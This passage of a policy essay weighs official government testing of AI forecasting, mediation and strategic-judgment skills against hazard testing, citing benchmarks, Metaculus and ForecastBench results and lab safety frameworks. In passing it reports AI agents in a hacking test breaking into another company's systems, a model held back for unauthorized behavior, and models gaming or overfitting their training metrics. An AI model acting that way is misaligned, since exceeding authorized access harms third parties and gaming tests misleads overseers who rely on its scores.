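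But this trains only one side. A deal at any price between $30 and $50 creates the same $20 of value, so once a deal is certain, a tougher buyer only takes more of that value from the seller. A benchmark for hard bargaining could therefore speed up the development of a skill that makes a mediator's job harder. A better environment might simulate the two towns and their reservoir, reward the model if both councils sign, and penalize it for revealing what either town said in confidence. It is unclear whether anyone can score such a task well enough for official use.

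A model can also learn to do well on a test without learning the skill it is meant to measure. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that after enough passes through the training data, forecasting models may drift toward answers near 0% or 100%, probably a sign that they have stopped searching and reasoning properly.

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) found similar problems in bargaining in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* They trained models to sell on contracts with seven to ten terms, then tested them against two buyers not used in training. One small seller, trained at a very aggressive setting, improved overall, but mostly against the buyer from the same model family as its training partners. It also began 53% of its turns with "I appreciate". When the sellers sold used cars, which they had never practiced, only two of the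 eight measured gains were clearly above zero.

Forecasting tests are partly protected from this, since a model cannot memorize the outcome of an event that has not happened yet. A mediation test would need many kinds of disputes and parties, and the testers would have to withhold some of them.

However, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want testing to speed up AI mediation skills, and a fully secret test would not do that. By their logic, a public test of a dangerous skill could speed up that skill too, so secrecy is an advantage in a hazard test such as the UK AI Security Institute's biology questions. For mediation, a government could publish some disputes for practice and keep others secret for the official score.

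### Whether tests have sped up skills before

The American government once ran a program much like this for search engines. In 1992 NIST started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which gave researchers a shared collection of documents, a set of queries, and judgments of which documents answered each query. Research groups competed each year and discussed the results at a workshop. The first TREC collection had about 750,000 documents, compared with about 12,000 in the largest collection in common use before it.

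Search systems then improved quickly. Researchers at Cornell University reran each year's version of their system on the original 1992 collection and found that it improved by 20% to 25% a year on average. By the seventh conference the gains had flattened, partly because researchers had moved on to newer tasks TREC had added. This is some evidence that research effort follows the tests.

Yet search might have improved without TREC. To estimate TREC's contribution, Rowe, Wood and colleagues surveyed researchers for *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (2010). On average, respondents credited TREC with 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. If that is even roughly right, a government test that cost about $29 million over 19 years had a large effect on a useful technology.

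The exact figure is open to doubt. Respondents had to guess what would have happened without TREC, and 91 of the 93 American respondents had used its test collections, so they may have favored it. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, told the study's researchers that TREC's influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies. Most of the period in question came after that. TREC also supplied scarce data, and a test that supplied no new data might have achieved less.

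Evidence from current AI models is weaker. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put models' results from many benchmarks on a single scale of ability and compared nine benchmarks on which major developers had reported scores with ten on which they had not. If developers were working hard on the benchmarks they report, models should look more capable on those. They did, but only by 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress at the rate the study measured, and the difference could easily be chance.

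This comparison was designed to detect gaming, so even a clear difference could have come from companies reporting only their best results. It also can't show what happens to a skill that has no benchmark, since all 19 skills had one. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that models' difficulty with continual learning, the ability to keep learning over long periods, may persist partly because nobody has a strong benchmark for it. This suggestion fits Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's argument, but it is a conjecture.

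Training experiments better separate the effect of a metric from general progress, because researchers can compare the same model before and after training. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the outcomes of real events and improved its Brier score by 27%. The trained model forecast better than a model from the same family about seven times its size.

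*Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports a similar experiment with more than 2,100 questions from Polymarket, a betting site. On 265 test questions, a small trained model scored 0.254 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, effectively a tie, but the small model cost about one-twentieth as much to run. However, neither experiment needed an official test. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also reports that one model trained on news-based questions has not been tested in expert tournaments or on bets with real money, so it is unknown whether its skill carries over.

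General progress can still outweigh such gains. In Tabacof and Joglekar's study, the smallest seller scored 0.460 out of a maximum of 1 after training at a better setting, while an untrained model about five times its size scored 0.525. Someone who spent months training the small model could have done better by waiting for a larger one. Training also raised the larger model's score to 0.601, so the method was still useful after the small trained model had been surpassed.

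I think the evidence supports the claim that

 a score can speed up a narrow skill when developers train on it. The evidence that publishing a benchmark has the same effect by itself is thinner, and comes mostly from people's recollections of TREC.

### Understanding the world and building technology

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden considers which improvements would last. He distinguishes AI that helps people understand and predict the world, through work such as forecasting and geopolitical strategy, from AI that helps them build new technology, through work such as coding and biological research. He suspects, but is not confident, that it would be good for understanding to advance faster, because new technologies can cause accidents or fall into the wrong hands.

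Finnveden gives four reasons to think that the ability to build technology and the ability to understand the world can advance at different speeds. People who build technology usually get better feedback from experiments, and they can more often rely on precise mathematical models. Their problems also tend to be more specialized, whereas understanding the world requires combining messy information from many fields. Finally, questions about the world are more often political, so people have to correct for bias. He acknowledges exceptions to all four.

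If he is right, developers will find it easier to improve models at building than at understanding, even if nobody intends to neglect it. The official tests of useful skills add to this tendency because they lean toward coding, science and mathematics.

Finnveden thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from avoidable mistakes by powerful people who don't want one but underestimate the danger. If he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about the danger, his estimate of the probability of a takeover would fall by more than half.

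Finnveden likes benchmarks for two reasons. The first is that a good benchmark can keep inspiring people to beat it for much longer than a clever technique stays useful. A technique for improving today's forecasts may be useless in two years, especially if it relies on human knowledge where later systems can rely on more computation. The second is that benchmarks can show AI companies and governments that AI advice is becoming good, so that they invest in it and prepare for it earlier.

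Finnveden is unsure that a forecasting benchmark would persuade officials, though. They may judge AI by how smart a model seems or by its scores on other tasks, and pay the benchmark little attention. Human professionals have never widely adopted forecasting with explicit probabilities, but Finnveden expects AI forecasting to be adopted more easily, partly because people already measure AI with numbers.

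BlueDot makes the more practical proposal that system cards report how well models do at safety research, cyber defense, pandemic preparedness and information integrity (helping people find out what is true). The list leaves out mediation, forecasting and strategic judgment, so even people who want tests of beneficial skills may overlook coordination.

BlueDot also estimates that about half of the tests in major system cards measure general abilities and the other half dangerous ones, but it gives no count, so this is best treated as an informal impression. Its warning about general abilities "dressed up in safety language" is more useful. Skill at Python helps with everything that involves Python, while skill at using a particular tool for inspecting other models mainly helps safety researchers. By this standard, a test of whether a model can draft terms that two hostile parties will both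 sign looks better than a broad test of strategy.

### Agreements that harm outsiders

Better coordination is good only if the people coordinating have acceptable aims. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that some tools could help "small cliques" gain and keep power to everyone else's detriment. They also worry that people could use tools for binding commitments to make credible threats, or to lock in decisions before understanding the consequences. In its later sketches of coordination tools, Forethought adds that AI companies might collude against the rest of society.

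Confidentiality makes misuse harder to prevent. Two governments may need a mediator that keeps their secrets, but so may two companies that want to fix prices. If outsiders can see everything, honest parties will hold back information and powerful ones can use the system for surveillance, but criminals can safely use a system that outsiders can't see into at all. Forethought has no settled answer.

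It still predicts that speeding up some versions of these tools would do more good than harm, partly because the public could use them to organize against cartels and coups. But it calls speeding up coordination tools in general "somewhat fraught" and does not yet say with confidence which ones to favor. As a partial safeguard, Finnveden suggests giving governments, opposition parties and companies access to AI forecasting and strategic advice at about the same time, so that they can check one another.

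The same concern applies to the design of mediation tests. Suppose two cement companies ask a model to help them agree on a minimum price. Both companies sign and are satisfied, and neither's secrets leak. The model would get full marks on a test that counts only signatures and confidentiality, and a developer who trained on that test would get a model that is good at forming cartels. The testers could include disputes in which the model should refuse to help, or subtract points for harm to people who aren't party to the agreement.

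Some cases would remain difficult even then. Forethought most hopes for an agreement in which competing AI companies all slow down, but that would also be an agreement among competitors to hold back their products. To score it, a tester would have to decide whether the public gains more from the added safety than it loses from the delay.

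## The case for testing hazards first

A testing body can value coordination skills and still decline to test them, because its staff and money are limited. Staff who spend a month writing a mediation test can't spend that month checking whether a new model can attack a power grid. The case for testing hazards first rests on four claims: hazard results lead to action, markets neglect hazards, only governments can run some hazard tests, and governments should not grade political judgment.

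### Results that hold up a release

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 is the best recent evidence that hazard results lead to action. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model with "High" dangerous capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after new test results, the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI paused the internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules and said it would have government agencies test the model.

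OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, the browser-hacking test on which Mythos Preview had scored 57% in July. Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model. It had already delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. These limits also block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

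A mediation score could not have had these effects, because no major developer's framework ties any action to one. Promises about hazards are also fairly easy to agree on. Karnofsky points out in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment that people who expect dangerous models soon can expect an if-then commitment to bring real safeguards, while those who think such models are far off can expect to pay for little beyond the tests.

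However, not all of OpenAI's caution came from capability tests. It paused some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a hacking test accidentally broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Later in September it held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, more because of how the model behaved than because of what it could do. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior.

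Anthropic's experience is more mixed. Anthropic (2026) credits its Responsible Scaling Policy with pushing it to build better filters, introduced in May 2025, against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. But it found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remain ambiguous, partly because stronger models come out before such a trial ends. It applied the safeguards as a precaution.

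Both companies therefore acted without proof of danger, because they couldn't rule it out. That kind of caution can make a test less valuable. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model could enable an attack costing $10 billion, and that safeguards costing $50 million would prevent the attack. If the developer would otherwise release the model without safeguards, a perfect test prevents $500 million of expected damage, at an expected cost of $2.5 million for safeguards. If the developer would install the safeguards anyway, the test only lets it skip them 95% of the time, which saves $47.5 million on average, about a tenth of the test's value in the first case.

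Hazard tests therefore matter most when commitments force reluctant companies to act, and it has become less clear that commitments do this. In February 2026 Anthropic separated the safeguards it will adopt regardless of its competitors from those it recommends to the whole industry, explaining that one company might be unable to adopt the strongest safeguards alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold a potentially unsafe model if a competitor has released one first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, but warns that other developers could use the change as an excuse.

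*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by one of the people who devised these policies in 2023, defends a looser standard. It argues that the promises never had to be ironclad, as long as falling short would be embarrassing enough to make companies work hard on safeguards. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to add some pressure by requiring developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

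The main reply is that test results for useful skills can also lead to action if someone decides in advance what to do with them. For example, a foreign ministry could commit to including a model's forecasts in its briefings if they beat its own analysts' forecasts on 200 questions, and to leaving them out otherwise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which is mainly about hazard tests, argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith". That argument applies at least as well to the strategic advice national leaders already take from models.

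Most bad forecasts would harm a ministry much less than a successful attack on a power grid would harm a country, though bad advice in a nuclear crisis might be an exception. The link from test results to safeguards is therefore a good reason to test hazards first, but it doesn't justify ignoring every other decision that a test could improve.

### Harm to people who never bought the model

Most victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or epidemic would not be the developer's customers. Suppose a hazard test costs $2 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm, and that the developer would bear only 2% of that harm, through lawsuits and lost sales. The developer would spend $2 million to save itself $1 million, even though society as a whole would gain $48 million. By contrast, a trader who uses AI forecasts keeps the profits from better ones, and so will pay to test which model forecasts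 best.

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) agree in *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, that some safety advances give a company little competitive edge while serving a common interest. They conclude, more hopefully, that competitors may cooperate on such work, as Boeing and Airbus do on aviation safety. An AI disaster would hurt the whole industry, so companies have some reason to pay for hazard tests, though they probably pay too little.

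But the same argument supports public tests of some coordination skills. Imagine 100 pairs of towns with disputes over water, where each pair would gain $100,000 from knowing which model mediates best. A $2 million test would be worth $10 million to them in total, but no pair would pay for it alone, and once the results were published, the others could use them for free. Similarly, a treaty between two nuclear powers protects neighbors who contribute nothing to reaching it. Markets also produce too few public warnings of wars and epidemics, because a trader who can predict a war has good reason to keep quiet.

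How well the market-failure argument applies to a skill depends on who benefits from that skill. The argument gives governments good reason to leave financial forecasting and price bargaining to private testers, but not to ignore mediation between towns or states.

### What public benchmarks leave out

If markets and universities neglect hazards, public benchmarks should contain few questions about them. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Bench-2-CoP* by comparing benchmarks with the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lists 13 capabilities and nine behavioral tendencies relevant to large-scale risk.

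The researchers reviewed the public documentation of five leading developers to see which benchmarks the companies used. They chose five of those benchmarks and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. The six benchmarks had 194,955 questions in total. Experts labeled a sample of 597 by hand, and the researchers compared three AI models' labels with the experts'. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labeled the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts on capabilities was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

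| Capability in the European code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategizing | 851 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Over 100,000 questions relate to a model's tendency to make up facts. Most come from a general knowledge exam, on which Gemini counted wrong answers as made-up facts.

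The judge misses about a quarter of the experts' labels, so the count of 17 could easily be off by several questions, but it would still be tiny. The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem. One of the six measures social bias, another measures common sense, and none was built to find dangerous abilities. The researchers found in their own review that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported results on a test from the biosecurity group SecureBio, but left that test out of their collection. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential hazard tests. Their count shows that popular general-purpose benchmarks barely cover hazards, but not that hazards go untested.

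The mix of questions in these six public benchmarks still supports testing hazards first. Official programs have many hazard tests and no coordination tests, but the benchmarks have 16 times as many questions on planning, forecasting and strategy as on weapons, hacking and autonomy combined. Official hazard tests may partly correct this opposite imbalance. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute has 20 tasks on self-replication, a topic on which the six benchmarks have no questions.

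However, the 851 questions are weak evidence that anyone publicly tests coordination skills. Two-thirds come from Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that were difficult for earlier models. All six benchmarks consist of fixed questions with known answers, so none can test forecasts of events whose outcomes are still unknown, and none has two parties negotiate a deal. Public benchmarks seem to test general reasoning more than either hazards or coordination.

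The European code also lists forecasting and strategizing among the capabilities that can contribute to large-scale risk. A regulator could therefore ask developers to test these skills as hazards without first deciding that they are useful.

### Few good studies of harmful uplift

Uplift studies come closer than question sets to measuring what policymakers fear, but there are few of them. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, collected nine public evaluations of how much AI models help people with harmful tasks. They measure help with a simple ratio:

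U = score with AI ÷ score without AI

If people score 20 points with only a search engine and 50 with a model as well, U is 2.5. If they score zero without the model and anything above zero with it, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would give that result the highest level of scrutiny.

Four of the nine evaluations did not report how many people took part. Among the others, the largest had 100 participants in four groups, and one had just 24 in three groups. Four reported only that their results were not statistically significant, without giving figures. Only one released its data.

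Groups this small can miss large effects. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, people who used Claude Sonnet 4 to draft plans for acquiring a bioweapon scored 1.7 times as high as people without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. This could mean that the model gave no real help, but it could equally mean that the study was too small. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would worry a safety expert, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They also want researchers to test the model alone, to learn whether participants contribute anything or just pass on its answers.

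The list leaves out the British institute's protocol-writing study and the laboratory trial with 153 participants, so the evidence is somewhat better than its nine entries suggest. It is still thin for decisions about releasing products that over a billion people use. Someone with £1 million for testing could reasonably spend all of it on one good uplift study.

This also weakens the claim that hazard results lead to sound action, because a 24-person study is weak evidence on which to base a safeguard. People who want hazards tested first can answer, probably rightly, that immature tests need more money, but then they can't dismiss mediation tests just for being immature.

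### Secret knowledge and early access

A university could write a good forecasting test from public questions, but it would struggle to test whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon, because the people who can grade the answers have security clearances and aren't allowed to discuss those answers. Secrecy also makes cooperation harder, since publishing a detailed test of weapons skills may help people who want to build weapons. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government institutes review study designs in private and keep secure records of the results.

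Governments can also get models earlier than most private testers could expect to. Under the American executive order of June 2026, the classified hacking tests determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks the developers of these models for access up to 30 days before any outside partner gets it.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers.

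Access and secrecy are good reasons for governments to run the hazard tests that nobody else can run, but governments also have secret knowledge about coordination. Intelligence agencies have years of forecasts that they could compare with what happened, and foreign ministries have records of failed negotiations and of what each side would privately have accepted. A test based on these records might be much more realistic than anything a university could build. Testers with early access to a model could also ask it forecasting questions during the same 30 days.

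### Grading political judgment

An official scoring a hacking test can check whether the attack worked, but one scoring advice on a blockade of Taiwan has to decide whether firmness or compromise was wiser, and half the legislature may disagree. A government could also reward, or seem to reward, models that agree with its policies. Developers who wanted good scores would then have a reason to make their models flatter whoever is in power.

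Testing an AI system's values also poses technical problems. Song and colleagues note that simple choices in experimental design can produce very different results. A critic who dislikes a ranking could probably reverse it with another reasonable version of the test. A ministry that graded strategic advice would face much stronger doubts than any raised by the National Security Agency's dual role in a hacking test.

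Forecasting is less exposed to bias. If a model gives a 70% chance that unemployment will exceed 5% in March, the published figure will show whether it did, and ministers already accept official statistics they dislike. An agency could still show bias in its choice of questions, for example by asking only about the opposition's failures, but outsiders could see this and complain. In mediation, the parties can judge whether to accept a deal. It is harder to test agreements that affect other people, because someone has to decide whose interests count. The fear of bias is therefore a strong reason to keep governments from ranking models on strategic judgment, a moderate one in mediation and a weak one in forecasting.

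### A smaller share or none

The best reasons for giving hazards most of the official testing budget are that hazard testing is linked to safeguards and that hazards can harm outsiders. Governments' special access helps determine which hazard tests they should run themselves, but has little bearing on what else they should test. The worry about bias still applies mainly to strategic judgment.

The arguments also apply differently to the three skills. Forecasting is the easiest for a government to grade fairly, but private buyers and public contests can do much of that testing. Mediation in public disputes has few buyers, so it has the strongest case for public funding. A government would most need to check an AI adviser's strategic judgment, but it would also have the most trouble publishing a credible ranking of that skill. A ministry could still test its own adviser privately.

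None of this justifies a rule against official tests of coordination skills. Spending nothing on them makes sense only if the last pound spent on hazards does more good than the first pound spent on coordination would. That may be true at the American center, which has $10 million a year. It is harder to believe of the British institute, where 2% of a £60 million budget would provide £1.2 million a year for a first test.

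## The case that the gap is smaller than it looks

A count of official tests leaves out private ones, and a government would waste money duplicating a good private test of coordination skills. In forecasting, two private programs score AI systems against skilled people throughout the year, and xAI and Google DeepMind have entered systems. There is much less private testing of mediation and strategic judgment, so the argument for a small gap is stronger for forecasting than for the other two skills.

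### Ten professionals against ten bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests between people and "bots", programs that typically combine a language model with news searches and instructions for estimating probabilities. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, outside developers can enter a main tournament every four months and a small one every two weeks. The prizes total about $175,000 a year. Professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records on the platform, answer some of the same questions.

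In the spring 2026 season, the bots answered 297 scored questions and ten professionals answered 99 of them. One question was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had an hour and a half, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them.

Metaculus then compares two teams. All ten professionals make up the human team. The bot team consists of the ten bots that scored best on the questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot can't join the team through lucky guesses on the questions that count. On a yes-or-no question, a team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. If the event happens, the bot team's score is:

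100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities that the teams gave to it not happening. Suppose the professionals give a ceasefire an 80% chance and the bots give it 60%. The bots lose 29 points if the ceasefire happens. They gain 69 points if it doesn't, because they gave that outcome a 40% chance and the professionals gave it only 20%. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

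From May to August 2026, the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports. The last column of this table converts each season's average into an example in which the professionals gave a 70% chance to something that then happened:

| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Bots' probability if professionals gave 70% |
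|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| May–August 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The bots were furthest behind in mid-2025 and had almost caught up by the following spring. The summer gap of 0.26 points is a statistical tie, because two equally skilled teams would differ by at least that much 93.5% of the time by chance alone. A single bad miss can easily outweigh a gap this small. If the professionals give an event a 10% chance, the bots give it 1%, and it happens, the bots score 230 points lower on that question. Over 100 questions, that lowers their average by 2.3 points, about nine times the summer gap.

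A tie doesn't prove that the teams are equal. In the spring, the 95% confidence interval for the bots ran from 4.9 points behind to 2.4 points ahead, so they could still have been somewhat worse. The best individual professionals also still do better than the bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

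The result also applies only to the best bots. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question. A ministry that picked a bot at random would probably get much worse forecasts than this result suggests.

Still, this is a better comparison with experts than many hazard tests have. Metaculus measures its professionals again each season, on the same questions as the bots. Its prizes also pay outside developers to get better forecasts from the models, which a government tester would have to do with its own staff. In the second quarter of 2025, a bot that Metaculus built with a single standard prompt came second out of 96. By spring 2026, the best of these simple bots came 18th out of 173, because outside developers had learned to get more from the models.

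### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup, in which people and AI systems compete as individuals. Each season has about fifty questions, such as who would win an election in Nepal, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and a system from the company Preseen came third. On August 20, a bot called laertes led the summer Cup with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI won the Cup for the first time in September.

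The win got more attention than the summer tie, but it is weaker evidence. It was based on about half as many questions as the spring comparison between professionals and bots, so luck matters more, and even if twenty entrants are equally good, one will finish first. The run of results is more convincing than the win alone. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and he has since changed his mind, but he works with Preseen and so has an interest in the answer.

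### What the ForecastBench scores mean

The second program, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people who forecast unusually well. Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. According to the research group Epoch AI, ForecastBench uses two types of question. It generates "dataset" questions automatically from sources such as economic statistics and records of political violence, and takes "market" questions from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or estimate their chances.

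The benchmark reports a Brier Index, which turns the Brier score into a scale from 0 to 100. Apart from an adjustment for the difficulty of the questions, the formula is:

index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, whose square root is 0.5, and so gets an index of 50. Perfect foresight gets 100. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the standings from around September 2026, to which this table adds approximate Brier scores:

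| Forecaster | Brier Index | Approximate Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialized AI system | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |

Harford explains that a forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to each event that happened and a 31.1% chance to each that didn't. That is much better than guessing, but still far from certainty. The best specialized system also forecasts much better than an ordinary language model, and an official who types a question into a standard chatbot may get forecasts no better than an ordinary person's.

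AI systems have also improved quickly on this benchmark. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced it, found that expert forecasters beat the best language model (p = 0.01). After the index appeared in March 2026, superforecasters still led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on those questions.

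The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that overall scores for Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. These values leave considerable room for a real human lead, especially over the xAI and Google DeepMind entries.

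### Objections from a company that sells human forecasts

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it objects mainly that ForecastBench compares current AI systems' forecasts with forecasts people made in July 2024. Those people worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although superforecasters normally do better in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

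This complaint largely doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, because their professionals are current and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's reports that professionals had led "by a large margin" in its critique, but the summer tie removes that support.

Two other objections are harder to dismiss. The first is that AI systems may copy prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute itself found a correlation of 0.994 between the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, and the market prices in its prompt. A system that repeats market prices would look skilled but give a ministry no new information. The second is Good Judgment's complaint that many "market" questions are easy to answer from existing data, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment gets its own topics from decision-makers, who tend to ask about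 unfamiliar situations with little data.

Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) accepts that AI now matches top human forecasters on traditional questions, but suggests that this success may not extend to other kinds. A minister usually wants a conditional forecast, such as how a new sanction would change the chance of a ceasefire. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the systems are probably still behind superforecasters.

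Causal questions are harder still. If governments tend to impose sanctions only when a war is already getting worse, a forecaster could correctly predict fewer ceasefires after sanctions even if the sanctions help. To study such questions, the institute uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

Forecasting is also weak on AI progress itself. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during the year. AI then solved one. This matters to people who want better forecasting to help manage the arrival of advanced AI, because AI progress is what they most need to forecast.

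Private testers found these weaknesses and are already building tests for some of them. The Forecasting Research Institute also planned new question types for fall 2026. A government that started its own forecasting test now would mostly be catching up to private testers.

### A mediator that groups preferred

The best-known experiment on AI mediation comes from an AI developer. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* in *Science* in 2024. The whole project involved 5,734 people in Britain. Small groups discussed political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and an AI system called the Habermas Machine wrote statements meant to win each group's support.

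Each participant first writes an opinion in private. A language model uses these opinions to write several candidate statements, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The participants then criticize the winning statement, and the system revises it to account for their criticisms.

For comparison, the researchers had some participants act as mediators and offered them money for writing statements their groups liked. The groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. They also rated the AI's statements as clearer and less biased, and often moved closer together after the exercise. The researchers got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a sample chosen to represent the British population.

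A 56% preference is a modest lead, since two equally good mediators would each get 50%. The human mediators were also ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the system can match a professional. The assembly is a useful replication, but the system's developers ran it, and they have an interest in a good result.

The bigger limitation is that participants gave up nothing by agreeing to a statement about the voting age. The two towns that share a reservoir would have to give up water, and each has a reason to exaggerate its needs. Participants also had no secrets to protect and no deal to keep afterwards. The experiment shows that AI can find wording that people with different opinions accept, which is one part of a mediator's job.

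Even so, the study tested AI mediation with thousands of people, which weakens any claim that nobody has measured it. The British government also has access to the expertise needed for such work. Christopher Summerfield, one of the study's senior researchers, later joined the UK AI Security Institute as a research director and worked on its persuasion experiments. The institute could probably run a mediation study without learning a new kind of research.

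### A benchmark of foreign-policy advice

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tests language models' strategic judgment through the advice they give in international disputes. The benchmark is a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, the company that later built the DualChem test with the American government. International relations experts wrote 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation between countries, and alliances. The first version covered seven models, and Jensen and colleagues later added an eighth, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.

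CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* found that all eight models it tested recommended more escalation when advising the United States, Britain or France than when advising China or Russia. Gemini 1.5, Qwen2 and the small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 leaned toward escalation, while the large version of Llama leaned toward reducing conflict. A ministry that switched to a smaller, cheaper version of the same model might therefore get more aggressive advice without realizing it.

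This is useful for an official to know, but the benchmark measures the models' leanings and doesn't show which model's advice would work. A model that always recommended backing down would look peaceful on the benchmark, and an aggressor who learned of its habit could exploit it. The results are also old for this field. All eight models came out in 2024, and a minister who consults AI in late 2026 is probably using something quite different.

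CSIS wants governments to take up such work. Its *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* recommends making routine testing of AI models standard practice in national security, with shared evaluation frameworks that agencies and developers can use before deployment. CSIS includes its own benchmark among those frameworks.

### How these efforts compare with hazard tests

| | Hazard tests | Metaculus contests | ForecastBench | Habermas Machine experiment | Foreign-policy benchmark |
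|---|---|---|---|---|---|
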